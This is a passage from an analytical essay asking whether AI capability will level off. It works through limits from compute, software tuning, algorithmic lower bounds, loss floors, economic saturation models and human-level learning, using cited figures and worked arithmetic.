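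The last row uses the gains small training runs made from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues estimate these at less than 100-fold, with less than tenfold from the changes they tested and less than tenfold from the others they found in the literature. The usual estimate for the period is 22,000-fold. The logarithm of 100 is 46% of the logarithm of 22,000, and 3^0.46 is about 1.7.

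This may be too pessimistic, because a developer whose computing power stopped growing today would still have an enormous amount and could keep looking for algorithms that work well at that scale. It could also be too optimistic if the easy discoveries ran out. Josephson expects hardware limits to slow progress but probably not halt it, and cites Dario Amodei, who says the leading companies regularly find improvements worth about 1.2 times the compute, sometimes twice, and very occasionally ten times. Three 1.2-times improvements a year would be enough for the last row.

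The second row's reassuring result depends on spending continuing to grow 3.5-fold a year, which the world economy can't support for long. If chips stopped improving and budgets grew only as fast as world output, effective compute would grow about threefold a year, barely faster than if compute itself stopped growing.

The table leaves out computation per task. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, its attempts are independent, and a program can recognise a correct answer. At least one of ten attempts will succeed 65% of the time, and at least one of a hundred almost always will. But if chips stopped improving, a hundred attempts would still cost a hundred times as much as one, and without a reliable check nobody would know which answer to keep.

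### The same machine, fifty thousand times faster

Better programming can make software run far faster on the same hardware. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues argue that such gains will have to replace much of what shrinking transistors used to provide. In their best-known example, a program that multiplies two large tables of numbers, the final version ran 62,806 times as fast as the first, according to Mytton's *Paper notes*.

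*Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023) gives the steps for a similar run, with 4,096 rows and columns in each matrix. All the versions ran on the same machine.

| Version of the program | Running time (seconds) | Gain over the version before | Share of the machine's top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | under 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 times | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 times | 0.014% |
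| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5 times | 0.09% |
| Compiler set to optimise | 55 | 3.3 times | 0.3% |
| Work spread over all processor cores | 3.0 | 18 times | 5.4% |
| Work divided into blocks, with instructions that handle several numbers at once | 0.39 | 7.7 times | 42% |

A job that took almost six hours now takes less than half a second, a speedup of about 53,000 times. Moore's law would take over 30 years to match that. But the job now runs at 42% of the machine's top speed (last column), so rewriting the same arithmetic can make it at most 2.4 times faster.

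Near the limit, even sensible ideas can fail. On a newer machine, Schardl tried a version that read from the processor's fastest memory half as often, but it ran about 20% slower because rearranging the data to avoid those reads used a part of the processor that was already busy with arithmetic.

An earlier version of the program reached only 2.7% of the newer machine's top speed, and careful rewriting by hand raised this to 58%, a 21-fold gain. Some apparent progress in software therefore comes from programmers adapting code to new hardware. If chips stopped changing, programmers could finish adapting their code, and this source of gains would end.

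Leiserson and colleagues write that these gains will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and will have diminishing returns. AI training is already near the bottom of the table. A run that uses 40% of its chips' rated speed can gain at most 2.5-fold from better programming. Ordinary business software has had far less tuning, because programmers' time used to cost more than the computing it would have saved. AI that writes code cheaply could make that tuning worthwhile, so the work machines do for customers might speed up for years on old chips.

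### What limits an algorithm

Going beyond a machine's top speed requires a method that takes fewer steps. For some problems, mathematicians have proved how few steps are possible.

The standard example is sorting a list by comparing two items at a time. A list of n items can start in n! different orders (n × (n − 1) × ... × 1). Each comparison has two outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. Any such method must therefore use at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, or about 18.5 million for a list of a million items. Merge sort, invented in the 1940s, never needs more than about 19 million for that list, so the eighty years of research since then could have reduced that maximum by less than 3%.

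Many textbook problems are in a similar position. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, report that around half of the problems in an earlier survey already have asymptotically optimal algorithms. The running time of these algorithms grows with problem size no faster than the proved minimum, though constant factors can still improve. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, put the figure from that survey at 64%.

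Progress in algorithms has slowed as well. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families already known, and the share fell in later decades. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021), the survey by Sherry and Thompson, suggests this may be because some algorithms were already optimal or because the easy discoveries had already been made.

One way around a proved limit is to accept a nearly correct answer. Finding the shortest route through 85,900 stops took the equivalent of one processor working for 136 years. An approximate method can handle 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. But only about a fifth of the 118 problems that Li and colleagues surveyed had gained much from approximation.

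They argue that a neural network of a given size does a limited number of calculations per answer, so it can only approximate answers to problems that need more. They conclude that if few problems have approximate methods with guaranteed accuracy, much of what AI learns will lack guarantees too. The argument is sound for a network working alone, but a model that can write and run an exact program isn't limited in this way. These limits also apply to people, so they are no reason to expect machines to stop at human level. These limits also usually describe the worst case, and a real delivery round may be much easier than that.

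Scaling laws contain another apparent limit, the unavoidable loss E, which Gundlach and colleagues set at 1.9 for their text collection. A loss of 1.9 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^(−1.9), or 15%.

Mistakes at work can keep falling even as loss approaches a floor. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard problem, and a new model gives it a probability of 99% where the old one gave 1%. The average loss falls by only ln(99)/10,000, or about 0.0005. That drop would be too small to see on a chart of loss, but the model would have gone from useless to reliable on the problems that a customer pays to have solved.

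Nobody has proved a limit on how well machines could do most paid work. A proof needs an exact statement of the task, and there is none for writing a persuasive legal brief or calming an angry customer. The lack of a proven limit could mean that machines have a lot of room to improve, or just that we can learn little about such jobs from mathematics.

### Ceilings on a test, a task and the value of more intelligence

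A plateau can reflect a limit in the test, in the task, or in the value of better performance. Once models get everything right, a test can't measure further improvement, and a harder one is needed.

Performance on a task reaches a ceiling when no better result is possible. Once a system can add up an invoice correctly, a more intelligent one can only do it more cheaply. Other tasks depend on physical processes that take time, such as concrete setting or patients responding to a drug. Intelligence can still reduce the number of attempts. If one drug candidate in ten works, a company needs ten trials on average to find one that does. If better predictions raise that to one in two, it needs two. Perfect predictions would reduce this to one trial, but that trial would take as long as before.

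The economic version of this argument concerns value. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a working paper from the Brookings Institution, divide the economy into physical work and "intelligence" work, meaning anything a person could do remotely. Total output is

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

P is the physical input, I the intelligence input, and τ the weight on P. The exponent ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, the two are complements. If intelligence then grows without limit while P stays fixed, the I term approaches zero and output levels off at τ^(1/ρ) × P.

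Their baseline is τ = 0.2 and ρ = −0.67. The table shows total output for this ρ and three others they try, with P, I and output all starting at 1.

| Intelligence input | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.67 (baseline) | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 8.7 | 33 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 10.5 | 163 | 487 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 11.2 | 9.8 million | no limit |

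In the baseline, the first tenfold increase in intelligence more than quadruples output, but an increase from 100 to 1,000 adds only about a fifth. Even if models kept improving after that, customers would have little reason to pay for better ones.

The height of the ceiling depends almost entirely on ρ, which nobody has measured for these two sectors. Kording and Marinescu take its value from studies of how easily machines replace workers in American factories, and they choose τ for illustration. A ceiling at five times today's output would matter a great deal, while one at ten million times would have no practical effect. Their model makes saturation plausible but does not show that it is close.

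They also point out that computers became vastly more powerful in the 1990s and 2000s, yet information technology never added more than about one percentage point to yearly economic growth. This is a good reason not to assume that the economy will grow as fast as computing power. Their evidence on AI itself is weaker. They cite Danish chatbot users who saved about 3% of their working time, but those chatbots were far less capable than the agents of late 2026.

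The physical input also grows. The contribution of America's productive capital, such as machines and buildings, has grown by about 3.4% a year since 1987. In the model, if the whole physical input grew at that rate, the ceiling on output would rise at the same rate, and the economy would keep growing at that pace.

The most serious objection is that robots could make the physical input grow much faster. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge this, but note that robots are getting cheaper much more slowly than AI. The price of industrial robots fell from over $100,000 to about $20,000 in 30 years, halving roughly every 13 years. By Kording and Marinescu's figures, the price of a given AI task halves about every six months.

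They add that if robots took over physical work, the model would still apply with new labels, a "human domain" and a "machine domain". That works only if people still do some essential work. If robots could build more robots, along with the factories and power stations they need, machines would supply both inputs. The limit would then come from land, materials, energy or customers who insist on human service. Saturation seems plausible while AI is cheap but capable robots are still expensive, and much less plausible as a permanent limit.

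### Is human level a natural stopping point?

The human brain shows that physics allows human-level performance, but *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that machines will have trouble going much further because of how they learn. A brilliant person who grew up in the rainforest would know its plants extremely well but wouldn't suddenly discover quantum physics. Models learn from human writing, which already condenses most of what people know. Any knowledge beyond that has to come from experiments, which are slow and, in fields such as drug discovery, increasingly expensive.

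According to the essay, simulations can't replace the experiments because they contain only what their designers already knew. Chess and Go are exceptions, since the simulated game is the real game. Some things, such as the weather, also remain unpredictable to any intelligence. The essay therefore predicts that AI will reach roughly the level of an extremely intelligent person who remembers all of human knowledge. That would be a very high ceiling, because no such person has ever existed.

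A machine that learns from people can still do better than they do. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right about 98% of the time, so a system that learned only from their answers could beat every one of them. This fails if they all make the same mistake, as experts in one field sometimes do.

Reinforcement learning goes further because it rewards answers that work, whether or not a person ever wrote them down. Game programs trained with it surpassed the best human players long ago. In 2026, AI systems began to prove famous open conjectures in mathematics. Nobody had written those proofs, so the models can't have copied them. These results rule out a general ceiling at the level of human experts.

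Results from Go are weaker evidence about fields that depend on experiments. Mathematics resembles Go because a computer can check a proof without waiting for results from the outside world. In biology and engineering, a machine can choose better experiments and run more of them at once, but each one still takes time. The essay therefore seems right that experiments limit the speed of progress in those fields, but it doesn't explain why progress should end at any particular level.

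Unpredictability also doesn't explain why machines would stop near human level. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days. This severely limits what intelligence can achieve, but the limit comes from the atmosphere, and computers already forecast far better than any person could unaided. One commenter on the essay makes a similar point about human brains, which are limited by slow neurons and the need to fit through the birth canal, limits that don't apply to machines.

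A ceiling near human level is most plausible where people have to judge the result. If experts grade a model's business strategies or essays, the model learns to produce what experts prefer. Once its work is better than they can recognise, their grades no longer help it improve. Real-world results could still provide a signal, since a strategy eventually makes or loses money, but that signal may take years to arrive and luck will obscure it. Machines could also keep becoming faster and cheaper after the quality of this work levelled off.
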